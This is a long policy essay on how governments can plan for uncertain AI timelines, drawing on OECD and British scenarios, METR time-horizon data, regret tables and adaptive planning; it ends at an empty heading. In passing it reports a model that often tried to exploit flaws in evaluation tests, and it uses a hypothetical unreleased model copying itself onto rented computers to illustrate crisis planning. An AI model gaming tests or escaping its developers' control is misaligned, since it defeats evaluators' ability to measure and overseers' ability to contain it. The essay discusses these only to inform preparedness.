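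The essay mainly argues that people should plan for a wide range of dates for the arrival of AI that transforms the world. Well-informed experts have disagreed for years, so anyone who adopts a narrow range must assume that most of them are wrong. Many experts are also very unsure of their own estimates. The author's median is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. Some of the essay's forecasts date from 2023, before AI did much AI research, so they are weaker evidence for such a wide range now.

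A wide range of forecast dates does not justify waiting. The author compares a minister who picks the most convenient date to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The uncertainty will probably last until the forecast events have begun, when only crude emergency measures will be left. Governments should therefore put more effort into preparing for an early date than its probability alone would justify.

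Governments should also prepare for transformative AI to arrive late. By Kokotajlo's estimates, it has a 28% chance of arriving in the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. A government that planned only for the most likely term would ignore a 65% chance that it arrives in a different one. Slow projects can also be worth starting. The author puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 20%, so a five-year programme to train AI inspectors would keep roughly 80% of its expected value despite the risk of finishing too late.

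Policies that suit an early arrival of advanced AI may do harm later. The author suggests that export controls could backfire by 2035, because they give China a reason to build its own chip industry and 13 years to get good at it. America would then have little or no lead to use up in a slowdown.

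## How uncertain AI progress through 2030 is

Two official sets of scenarios can help a government decide how wide a range of futures to prepare for. In February 2026, the OECD published scenarios for AI in 2030, and in June the British government published an updated set. AI has already gone beyond the slowest of the OECD's scenarios in mathematics and software.

### The OECD's four scenarios

Hobbs and colleagues based the OECD's scenarios on evidence available up to October 2025. They reviewed research, interviewed AI experts and listed the main things that could speed up progress or hold it back. One was whether companies could keep increasing the computing power they use for training. Another was whether training AI on problems with checkable answers, which had produced large gains in mathematics and coding, would also improve its reasoning about messier problems. They also extended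 past trends, but mainly to put numbers on scenarios they had built by other means.

If progress stalls, the best AI in mid-2030 resembles the best in 2025. It does tasks that take a person a few hours, and it needs detailed instructions and checking. If progress slows, AI handles well-defined tasks that take hours or days. If progress continues, AI does many professional tasks on a computer that would take a person a month, while people set the goals and limits. If progress accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at most or all kinds of mental work, although robots still mostly lag behind.

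Hobbs and colleagues give historical examples for the two slower scenarios. Airliner speeds rose sharply between 1930 and 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound. Scientists found many new antibiotics from the 1940s to the 1960s, and fewer once they had exhausted the easy discoveries. So rapid progress can end fairly abruptly. But drag is a known physical limit, and nobody has identified a comparable one for AI.

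Electric power comes closest to limiting the growth of training runs, but Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that companies can keep enlarging them at the recent rate until about 2030, when one run could use 10,000 times the computing power that trained GPT-4. Companies could run out of money sooner. The cost of the computing power to train a frontier model rose 2.8-fold a year from 2015 to 2024. At that rate, a run that cost $100 million in 2025 would cost about $17 billion in 2030, and investors will pay that only if they expect a return.

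Hobbs and colleagues gave no probabilities because they thought the future of AI too uncertain. The experts they consulted had little confidence in their ability to predict the rate of progress, and agreed that the evidence could not rule out any of the four scenarios. But a scenario that can't be ruled out could have a 2% chance or a 40% chance of happening, and a finance ministry would spend very different amounts preparing for it in each case.

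### Britain's five scenarios

The Government Office for Science developed its original scenarios in 2023 from five uncertainties, of which AI capability was only one. Each uncertainty had two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. Analysts removed those that made no sense, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

For the 2026 edition, the office kept the method but rewrote all the evidence. AI had changed from chatbots into agents that can carry out long tasks, and the largest technology firms had more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025. The office also made job losses a separate uncertainty, since many people could use AI without widespread job losses. The six uncertainties are now capability, who controls AI and who can access it, security, adoption, job losses and global cooperation.

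| Scenario | AI by 2030 | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of mental tasks | Limited adoption, with job losses in certain sectors and most harms under control |
| Open Frontier | Outperforms people at a minority of mental tasks | Significant adoption, considerable job losses and many harms that are hard to contain |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most mental tasks | An economic boom in which people stay involved in most tasks and many new jobs appear |
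| Transformation Economy | Matches most people at most mental tasks | Widespread job losses, with most of the profits going abroad |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all mental tasks | Substantial growth, widespread job losses and severe risks from AI that does not act as intended |

None of the five British scenarios includes a plateau in AI capabilities. The office declined to estimate how likely each scenario is, but its statement that capabilities will continue to increase is a forecast, and probably a correct one. Still, a department that tested its plans only against these scenarios would not consider what happens if AI stops improving, a possibility the OECD's scenarios include.

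### The OECD's extrapolation for software

The OECD's numbers for software come from METR's time horizons. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

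Hobbs and colleagues started from 137 minutes, METR's figure for OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. (Their text also gives 217 minutes for GPT-5, probably a misreading of "2 hours 17 minutes", which is 137.) They used the long-run doubling time of seven months and applied a different rule in each scenario. There are 56 months between October 2025, when their evidence ended, and June 2030, which is enough for eight doublings at the constant rate. The rules then give these results:

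| Scenario | Rule | Time horizon in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | One more doubling, then a plateau | 4.6 hours |
| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | About 57 hours |
| Continues | Every doubling takes seven months | About 585 hours |
| Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | About 90,000 hours |

Hobbs and colleagues count 24-hour days, so they describe the second result, 57 hours of work, as two days, although it is about seven working days. Similarly, 585 hours is 24 of their days but nearly 15 weeks for someone who works 40 hours a week. They stop extrapolating at one month, or about 730 hours, because they think the measure breaks down beyond that. A minister who took their "month" for a normal working month would underestimate it by a factor of more than four.

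The fourth line is highly sensitive to its rule that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 7 months, the second 6.3, the third 5.67 and so on, the total can never exceed 70 months, however many doublings there are. The line therefore reaches infinity in August 2031, which is an artefact of the rule. Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% "relatively arbitrary" and calculate that AI would reach the level of this scenario in 2027 if each doubling took 30% less time than the last, in 2034 if it took 3% less, and by 2037 with no acceleration. Nobody can measure a difference of a few percentage points from the handful of frontier models released each year.

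### How the extrapolation compares with 2026

METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, seven months after GPT-5 came out. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives the model's time horizon as at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

If all four OECD lines started in August 2025, they would have reached about 4.6 hours seven months later, after one doubling. The measured horizon was about three and a half times as long. The lines would be even lower if they started in October. With the August start, they would range from 3.9 to 4.9 hours if the slowdown or acceleration also affected the first doubling.

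That comparison is a little unfair to the OECD, because METR changed its tasks in January 2026. It expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and fixed or removed some that were confusing or easy to cheat on, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1*. The estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. If the OECD's lines start at 214 minutes, they reach 7.1 hours in March 2026, or 7.7 at most. The lower end of the interval for Mythos Preview, 8.5 hours, is still above that.

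GPT-5's interval on the new tasks runs from 117 to 480 minutes, and doubling 480 minutes gives 16 hours. Progress may therefore have been on the OECD's line all along, with METR having underestimated GPT-5. But much of the error comes from which tasks are in the set, and an unusually hard set would lower both models' scores, so it would be a coincidence if METR had badly underestimated only one of them.

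Later measurements show the same pattern. On 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's figures using longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, while the fastest OECD line, starting from 214 minutes, would have reached only about 17 hours by November. Even if the new tasks inflated the estimate by 55%, as the January change did for GPT-5, the equivalent on the old tasks would be about 26 hours.

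The OECD's lines were too low mainly because they assumed a seven-month doubling time, the average for 2019 to 2025. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had already mentioned that the doubling time might have fallen to four months in 2024. Using the seven-month average was defensible because the evidence for the faster rate came from few models, but all four scenarios started from that average, including the one in which progress accelerates. Varying the starting rate would have produced a more useful range.

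March's result can't show which of the four scenarios is right, because the lines had hardly separated after seven months. It also can't rule out a later stall. Restarting the same four rules from 40 hours in November 2026, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, gives a mid-2030 time horizon of 80 hours if progress stalls, about 2,200 hours if it slows and about 158,000 hours if it continues. The last figure is nearly 80 years of one person's work and has little practical meaning. The new figure for slowing progress is almost four times the old one for continuing progress. The measurements of 2026 moved the whole range upwards and widened the gap between stalling and continuing from a factor of 128 to a factor of about 2,000.

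### How far the measurements can be trusted

METR says its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable on the tasks it used until November. The Decoder reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

Some of METR's results depend on how it scores cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR (2026) tested in June, often tried to exploit flaws in the tests. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours when it counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. If a law applied to any model with a horizon above 40 hours, whether it covered this one would depend on how those attempts were scored.

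Multiplying task length by the same amount doesn't always add the same difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the rise in AI's time horizon from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026 less impressive, because nearly three of its roughly seven and a half doublings were below 30 minutes. But GPT-5 and Mythos Preview are both well above 30 minutes, so the finding doesn't explain why Mythos Preview was so far ahead of the OECD's lines.

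The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single measurement. In the blog post *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. Individual horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Doubling every human time would double every horizon but leave the growth rate the same. The trend would be wrong if the errors differed between short and long tasks. For example, METR may have used more skilled people for the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

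Other researchers have also run out of hard tests. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates how long a task the model can do without writing out its reasoning. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 sets of questions. To get a rough estimate, the researchers added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

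The OECD's fastest scenario depends partly on AI helping to build better AI. The evidence on this was mixed in 2025. Hobbs and colleagues cite one set of trials in which AI assistants helped programmers finish 26% faster, and another trial in which AI tools slowed experienced developers by about 20%, although the developers thought they had worked faster.

The newest evidence suggests that AI is having a large effect on the pace of AI research. METR spent months studying research at Anthropic with deep access to the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's conclusion that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also concluded that AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase.

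Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. Researchers at both organisations were still very unsure how to interpret what they had seen. The estimate also covers only one company over about a year.

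A one-time increase in the speed of AI progress would matter much less than one that keeps growing. If progress stayed at twice the old rate from November 2026 to June 2030, those 43 months would bring about seven years of progress at the old rate. If the rate doubled again every year, they would bring about 23 years. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the study, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. But the acceleration may not compound, because research may get harder as the easy improvements run out, or it may have to wait for chips and experiments. METR has found no such bottleneck so far, but that is weak evidence about the much higher speeds in the extrapolation.

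### The record of forecasters

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. The institute's review that year found that both groups had also underestimated progress on several standard AI tests. It found no link between people's accuracy on these short-term questions and how dangerous they thought AI would be in the long run. Governments therefore can't use short-term accuracy to decide whose view of long-term risk is right.

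People who follow AI closely have made the same mistake. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40. Seven weeks later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) explained that this forecast already looked much too conservative, because a model released in February had reached about 12 hours. By November, GPT-6 Astra had reached about 40 hours. An outcome given a 20% chance should happen one time in five, so the forecast wasn't terrible. It is more concerning that Cotra had underestimated progress before, since a well-calibrated forecaster should be too high about as often as too low.

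Some expectations were too high. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, saw reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an 8-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. Models reached eight hours about six months later, so a government that had prepared for August 2025 would have been too early. *METR Time Horizons* predicted in early 2026 that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, when companies could no longer rapidly expand the type of training behind the recent gains. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet, but most of the 2026–2027 period is still to come.

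RAND's researchers called the methods for forecasting AGI immature, and it is hard to check whether such forecasts are well calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated if things they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives ten independent events a 20% chance each, four or more of them will still happen about one time in eight. AGI will arrive at most once, and people define it differently, so two forecasters can give different dates even if they expect the same progress.

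Forecasters can practise on questions that are settled sooner, such as how AI will score on tests, but their forecasts tend to be right or wrong together. Someone who underestimated AI in general will miss on mathematics, science and reading, and those misses are closer to one mistake than to three. Good scores on such tests may also be a poor guide to when AI could run a tax office.

### Expert views in late 2026

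Rapid progress has led some people to shorten their forecasts. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews many AI researchers, used to think superintelligence was probably most of a decade away or more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of how fast it improved at mathematics.

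But mathematics is unusually easy to check, so it could be a poor guide to other work. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who debated the question on Patel's podcast two weeks later, still has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. Erdil also gives about a 20% chance that AI will rapidly improve itself and surpass every human expert before 2029.

The two forecasts are closer than their headline dates suggest. Full automation would probably require AI to do physical work too, so it should come later than AI that matches the best experts. Erdil, who expects slower progress, also sees about a 20% chance of an upheaval within roughly two years.

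### What has become clearer and what has not

It is much less uncertain whether AI can do long tasks when a computer can check the result. In the OECD's stalled scenario, AI in 2030 can do some university-level mathematics but does not reason like a researcher, as it does in the slower-progress scenario. AI has since proved theorems that had been open for decades. In software, GPT-6 Astra has a time horizon of about 40 hours, compared with 4.6 hours in 2030 under the stalled scenario. Governments can now plan for AI to be at least this good at such work in 2030, because models would keep their current abilities even if progress stopped.

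AI has done worse at work that takes judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Companies train AI largely by rewarding right answers, which is difficult when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is right. These results fit one of the OECD's less discussed variations, in which AI becomes excellent at coding and mathematics but its skill doesn't carry over to other work. They are also a reason to doubt that AI will soon improve itself without help, since choosing what to research next takes judgement. But each result comes from a single test of current models, and people have often been wrong about what the next models would fail to do.

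Reliability remains very uncertain, and it matters most to agencies that buy AI. GPT-5's time horizon was 137 minutes at a 50% success rate but 26 minutes at 80%. Extending a curve through those two points gives about half a minute at 99%. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure because it would need many more tasks to measure one. The true figure may be longer, since METR (2026) found that the type of curve it uses tends to understate horizons at high success rates.

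A benefits agency would learn more from knowing which tasks an AI agent fails at than from any of these averages. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the agency knew which claims an agent always handles correctly, it could safely give the agent more claims than the average suggests.

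Physical work is harder to predict because there is less data, and trends differ greatly between tasks. Hobbs and colleagues report these figures from METR's 2025 study:

| Task | Longest task at 50% success | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 741 minutes | 2.5 months |
| Software | 137 minutes | 7 months |
| Mathematics problems | 119 minutes | 2.9 months |
| Driving a car | 93 minutes | 20 months |
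| Finding things on websites | 2.5 minutes | 5 months |
| Operating a computer | 1.8 minutes | 4 months |
| Controlling a simulated robot arm | 1.8 minutes | 6 months |

Over the 56 months to mid-2030, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the length of task AI can complete by 256, and a 20-month doubling time multiplies it by about 7. At the slower rate, the length of drive AI can handle would grow from 93 minutes to roughly 11 hours. The robot arm is improving quickly, but only in simulation. Hobbs and colleagues note that real robots struggle with new surroundings and that developers have too little good data to train them. In their slower-progress scenario, robots in 2030 still work mostly in controlled places such as warehouses. A transport or social care ministry therefore has good reason to plan for slower change than a ministry whose staff work at computers, although a breakthrough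 in robotics would upset that plan.

Better forecasts of AI capability would also leave it uncertain how many people will use AI and for what. In Britain's Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios, AI reaches the same level by 2030, but job losses are limited to certain sectors in one and considerable in the other. An employment ministry that knew exactly how capable AI would be in 2030 would still have to prepare for both outcomes.

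## Whether any policy does well in every scenario

When forecasts leave a wide range of futures possible, a government can look for a robust policy, one that does acceptably well in many of them even if it is the best in none. Planners have developed several methods for finding such policies, mostly in work on floods, pollution and national security. An invented example shows the reasoning behind these methods and how easily the choice of policy can change.

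### A regret table

Suppose a government is choosing between three policies for frontier AI. It can wait, adopt adaptive measures (such as incident reporting, testing and rules that officials revise on a set cycle), or put strict limits on training now. The figures below are costs to society in billions of dollars, including the burden of the rules and the harm they fail to prevent.

| Policy | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress accelerates |
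|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| Adaptive measures | 5 | 12 | 45 |
| Strict limits now | 25 | 20 | 25 |

Each policy has the lowest cost in one scenario. A policy's regret is the difference between its cost and the cost of the best policy in the scenario that occurs. If progress accelerates, strict limits have the lowest cost, at 25, while waiting has a cost of 100, so a government that waited would have a regret of 75.

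| Policy | Regret if progress slows | If it continues | If it accelerates | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 18 | 75 | 75 |
| Adaptive measures | 5 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Strict limits now | 25 | 8 | 0 | 25 |

A government that followed minimax regret, the rule of choosing the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest, would choose adaptive measures. The rule doesn't require probabilities, which makes it attractive when experts can't agree on them.

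But this result is sensitive to the figure for adaptive measures under acceleration, which is among the hardest in the table to estimate. If that figure is 55 instead of 45, the largest regret for adaptive measures rises to 30 and strict limits become the preferred policy. The switch happens at 50, so an 11% error is enough to change the policy.

Adding an option that nobody following the rule would choose can also change which policy the rule recommends. Suppose someone proposes a total pause on AI development, with losses of 60, 55 and 15 in the three scenarios. Its largest regret is 60, so nobody following the rule would choose it. But a pause is now the best policy under acceleration, which raises the regret of adaptive measures there to 30 and makes strict limits the best choice under the rule. An official who wanted strict limits could therefore get them by proposing a pause.

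Probabilities avoid that problem but bring back the need for a forecast. Let p be the probability that progress accelerates, and suppose the other two scenarios are equally likely. The expected costs are then

adaptive measures: 8.5(1 − p) + 45p

strict limits: 22.5(1 − p) + 25p

where 8.5 and 22.5 are the average costs of the two policies when progress doesn't accelerate. Strict limits are cheaper once p is above 14/34, or about 41%. Waiting is never the cheapest under these assumptions. It would be if a slowdown were more than about 88% likely and the other two scenarios split the rest equally.

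Judgements about how likely acceleration is and how bad it would be also affect each other. If the estimated loss under acceleration rises from 45 to 55, the probability of acceleration at which strict limits become the better choice falls from 41% to 32%. A minister who calls adaptive measures the robust choice has therefore judged that acceleration is fairly unlikely or that the measures would work fairly well if it happened.

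### Robust decision making

Three scenarios are far too few to establish that a policy is robust. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, describe a method called robust decision making, which they developed at RAND and which uses computers to compare policies across hundreds to millions of scenarios. It works roughly like this:

1. People with different views list the available policies, the main uncertainties, the ways they would measure success and the possible relationships between all of these.
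2. A computer model calculates each policy's regret in a large number of futures.
3. Analysts pick a policy that looks robust and have the computer search for futures in which it fails.
4. They redesign the policy to cope with those failures, then search again.
5. When redesigning stops helping, they calculate how likely the remaining failures would have to be before some other policy was the better choice.

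Leaving out a plausible future is a worse error here than including an impossible one, because people can discard an absurd scenario when they notice it affecting the result, but they can't test a policy against a future nobody generated.

Lempert and colleagues tried the method on economic growth and pollution in the twenty-first century. They began with 16 fixed policies for reducing pollution per dollar of output, and every one failed badly in a wide range of futures. Moderate policies did too little where the environment was fragile, and aggressive ones wasted money where the problem would mostly have gone away without them. A target that governments had to meet at any cost did better, but it failed where cutting pollution in poorer countries was very expensive.

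They then kept the target but capped each region's annual spending on it at 1% of its output. Out of 2,278 futures, this policy had high regret in only 51. Another policy would be better only if each of those 51 futures were nearly ten times as likely as each of the rest, which would give the 51 a combined probability of a little under one in five. People who could never agree on odds for thousands of futures might still agree on whether that probability was too high.

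They found that a moderate policy did well in all three scenarios published by another research group, but could fail catastrophically after slight changes to the assumptions behind the grimmest one. A department that tests a draft rule only against the OECD's four scenarios or Britain's five could miss a similar weakness.

Whether a policy looks robust also depends on what is measured. In one future, carrying on as usual had no regret when Lempert and colleagues counted only conditions in rich countries, but overwhelming regret when they counted the environment and the whole world. Similarly, two ministries may find different AI policies robust if one measures productivity and the other counts the risk of a catastrophe.

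Applying the method to frontier AI is harder because it requires a model of how AI capability affects society, and Sarma and colleagues point out that no such model has validated parameters. Analysts can partly compensate by varying the relationships in the model as well as the parameter values. Still, if ten thousand scenarios share one bad assumption, analysts could easily place too much confidence in the results.

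### Adaptive pathways

The policies that did best in the pollution study could change as conditions did. With adaptive pathways, planners go further and plan whole sequences of measures. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the method with a long-term water plan for the Rhine delta in the Netherlands. The work was motivated partly by new Dutch climate scenarios in 2006, which had forced officials to update plans based on the old ones. The government wanted plans that depended less on any one set of scenarios.

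Planners using the method begin with an objective, such as keeping a city dry, and work out the conditions under which the present defences would no longer meet it. A sea wall might be high enough for one metre of sea level rise, whether that takes 40 years or 100. They do the same for each measure that could follow the wall, and only then use scenarios to estimate when each limit will be reached. Next they map the possible sequences of measures and compare their costs. The final plan states what to build now, how to keep later options open, and which measurements should prompt a switch to another sequence, early enough to finish the next defence before the old one fails.

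The Dutch government's flood and water programme follows this approach. Its web page *Adaptive delta management* describes having several strategies ready and switching quickly if circumstances change. According to the page, an earlier set of flood defences, the Delta Works, took decades to complete.

London's flood plan is probably the best example of what happens afterwards. The Environment Agency published it in 2012, and its pathways can cope with more than four metres of sea level rise (London Climate Change Partnership, 2021). The agency checks indicators such as the condition of the defences every five years and updates the plan every ten. After the first full review, it moved the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050, and the deadline for choosing the barrier's long-term future from 2050 to 2040 (Environment Agency, *Major updates to Thames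 Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*). The review also found that the costs and benefits of the long-term options had become closer, so the agency kept them all open instead of focusing on its two early favourites.

A regulator could draw a similar map for frontier AI. The regulator's objective might be that no company uses or sells a dangerous model before someone independent has tested it. Voluntary testing would stop meeting that objective if a leading company refused to take part. Compulsory tests before release would stop meeting it once the main danger came from models that companies use internally, so the regulator might next place inspectors inside the companies. It wouldn't need to know what year any of this would happen.

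The comparison with floods has limits, though. When the Environment Agency found that a deadline was 15 years too late, it still had 27 years to meet the new one. AI, by contrast, passed the OECD's software projections within months. Unlike the sea, a company might also change its behaviour to avoid a threshold. The agency's later options are mostly familiar engineering, but some of the later steps for AI don't exist yet, such as a reliable way to check that rival companies have all slowed down.

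### Capability-based planning

Governments often prepare for the crisis they consider most likely. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but planners did not anticipate a disease like Covid-19, which people without symptoms could spread. In capability-based planning, which comes from defence and homeland security, planners instead identify what a government would need to be able to do in many different crises.

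*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to four kinds of threat: people losing control of AI, AI helping a small group seize power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each kind, its scenarios vary systematically. A cyber scenario, for example, can be deliberate or accidental, involve few or many actors, and have a human or an AI take the decisive step, which gives eight combinations.

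They describe each capability as an action and a target, such as cutting off a model's access to computing power. Raters then judge whether a scenario would call for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time and whether anything else could replace it. They also score how much good and how much harm it would do. Finally, the government picks a rule for ranking the capabilities. The rule might favour those that help in the most scenarios without serious side effects, or those that matter in the worst scenarios.

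Suppose an unreleased model copies itself onto rented computers. Even without knowing how likely this is, officials can see that no agency is responsible for detecting it, or that no one has the legal power to order the cloud company to shut the model down.

The pilot covered only 13 of the 65 listed capabilities, with at most two ratings each, so its rankings are illustrative. Coordination among government institutions and joint action with other countries ranked highest under nearly every rule. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if a full exercise gave the same result, a government could start preparing before deciding how much risk to accept.

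Some of that agreement arises because four of the five rules accept capabilities that are only partly effective, and so tend to favour the same ones. The fifth counts only capabilities that would change the course of the crisis. Mobilising institutions is useful almost everywhere but seldom stops a crisis by itself, so it qualified under this rule in only 4% of scenarios. Cutting off access to a deployed model qualified in 32%, the highest share.

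### Which AI measures depend on the forecast

Sarma and colleagues separate policies that are useful whenever advanced AI arrives from those that suit only one timeline. Their test also works for incident reporting and cyber defence:

| Measure | If progress slows | If progress accelerates | Dependence on the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing capacity | Officials can check the products that agencies already buy | Officials can spot dangerous capabilities before release | Low |
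| Incident reporting | Reports reveal which existing systems cause harm | Reports give some warning, if they arrive within days | Low |
| Cyber defence | It protects against the criminals of today | It protects against far more capable attackers | Low for starting, higher for the amount to spend |
| Labour policy | Governments can watch the job market and adjust | Governments need working systems to support many people at once | Low for building the systems, high for using them |
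| Training limits | Society gives up benefits for little extra safety | Limits could prevent the worst outcomes | High |

The measures that depend least on forecasts mostly build skills and institutions. A good testing team can switch to a new kind of AI, even one that makes rules written around today's training methods useless.

Labour policy belongs partly in both groups, because governments can delay heavy spending on displaced workers until job losses are visible, but the systems that deliver it, such as expanded unemployment insurance, take years to build. Sarma and colleagues add that if AI took over a wide range of office work at once, retraining might not help much, because there might be few comparable jobs left. A government that expects rapid change should therefore focus more on supporting incomes and less on retraining.

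Even if a measure is worthwhile in every scenario, the right budget for it varies. A country might need 50 AI testers if progress slows and 2,000 if it accelerates. It has good reason to hire the first 50 because it needs them in both cases, but whether to hire the next thousand depends on which scenario it expects.

People with opposite forecasts agree on some of these measures. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in November 2025, three of the forecasters behind *AI 2027* wrote jointly with Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect much more gradual change. All five supported transparency from developers, independent audits and more government capacity to track AI. They also wanted to keep AI from controlling critical systems by itself or improving itself unmonitored. This agreement is better evidence of robustness than one team's scenarios, because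 each side had good reason to reject measures that made sense only under the other's forecast.

### Measures that are too weak in the worst case

A policy that everyone can accept may do too little when it matters most. People who want to act now on the forecast of rapid progress worry that this is true of adaptive measures, since they think some losses would be permanent. The capability pilot gives them some support, because the most widely useful capabilities in it were rarely the decisive ones.

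Analysts using robust decision making would respond by redesigning the policy. In the regret table, the government could supplement the adaptive measures with emergency limits on training that it prepares now and uses only if progress accelerates. Suppose this combination costs 8 if progress slows, 15 if it continues and 33 if it accelerates. Its largest regret is then 8, compared with 20 for adaptive measures alone. Strict limits now would have a lower expected cost than the combination only if acceleration were more than about 58% likely, up from 41% without the emergency limits.

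The improvement depends on the emergency limits working. If they failed half the time, and the package cost 48 under acceleration when they failed, its average cost in that scenario would be 40.5. The threshold would fall back to about 42%, almost where it began, so the package would do very little to weaken the case for strict limits.

Preparing for the worst case may also be less of a burden than it seems. Sarma and colleagues argue that plans for harder scenarios often produce tools that are useful in easier ones. In the capability pilot, the capabilities needed only in the most extreme scenarios were all ways to contain models and the computers and infrastructure they run on. A government might be able to prepare these few capabilities without restricting anyone in the meantime.

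In some futures, though, no available policy does well. The pollution policy with the spending cap had its worst result in a future where environmental damage caused waves of epidemics. Even the best alternative did badly there, though much less so. Lempert and colleagues suggested looking for new kinds of measures that might help, such as better public health. They also accepted that some extreme futures may require a policy that is costly in most of the others. If AI acceleration is one of these futures, a government has to decide which futures to be less prepared for, and someone who thinks acceleration very likely can reasonably prefer strict limits.

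### The judgement behind unweighted scenarios

Another objection is that leaving out probabilities hides the most important judgement. Averaging costs across the three scenarios in the regret table gives each a weight of one third, and adaptive measures do better than strict limits, with an average cost of 20.7 against 23.3. If an analyst splits acceleration into two scenarios with the same costs, one led by American companies and one by Chinese companies, acceleration's total weight rises to one half. The average cost becomes 26.75 for adaptive measures and 23.75 for strict limits, so strict limits now do better even though nothing about the world has changed.

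The US government once derived a national list of emergency capabilities from 15 planning scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism, so the list leaned towards terrorism too. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their own work. They don't assign weights to their scenarios, but they accept that this is itself a stance, because the mix of scenarios then acts as the weighting. Every scenario in their library fits at least two of Britain's five official scenarios, but most fit Take-Off, which has the fastest progress, much better than they fit the one with the slowest.

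Minimax regret avoids this trap, because duplicating a scenario does not change the largest regret. But it gives full weight to the most extreme scenario included, however unlikely, so the result depends mainly on the decision to include that scenario.

The best reply is to bring in probabilities at the end, when there are fewer to argue about. The 41% threshold in the regret table came from this approach. As with the benefits agency's manual backup, ministers only have to say whether their estimate is above or below the threshold, and legislators can challenge the answer. People whose estimates are close to the threshold will still disagree about what to do.

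Publishing more numbers would also help. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that wrote five AI scenarios, recommends pairing scenario exercises with specific, quantified projections. Britain's Government Office for Science could do this without favouring any of its scenarios. For example, it could state what would have to happen to AI spending by 2028 for each one to remain plausible.

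### Using scenarios as stress tests

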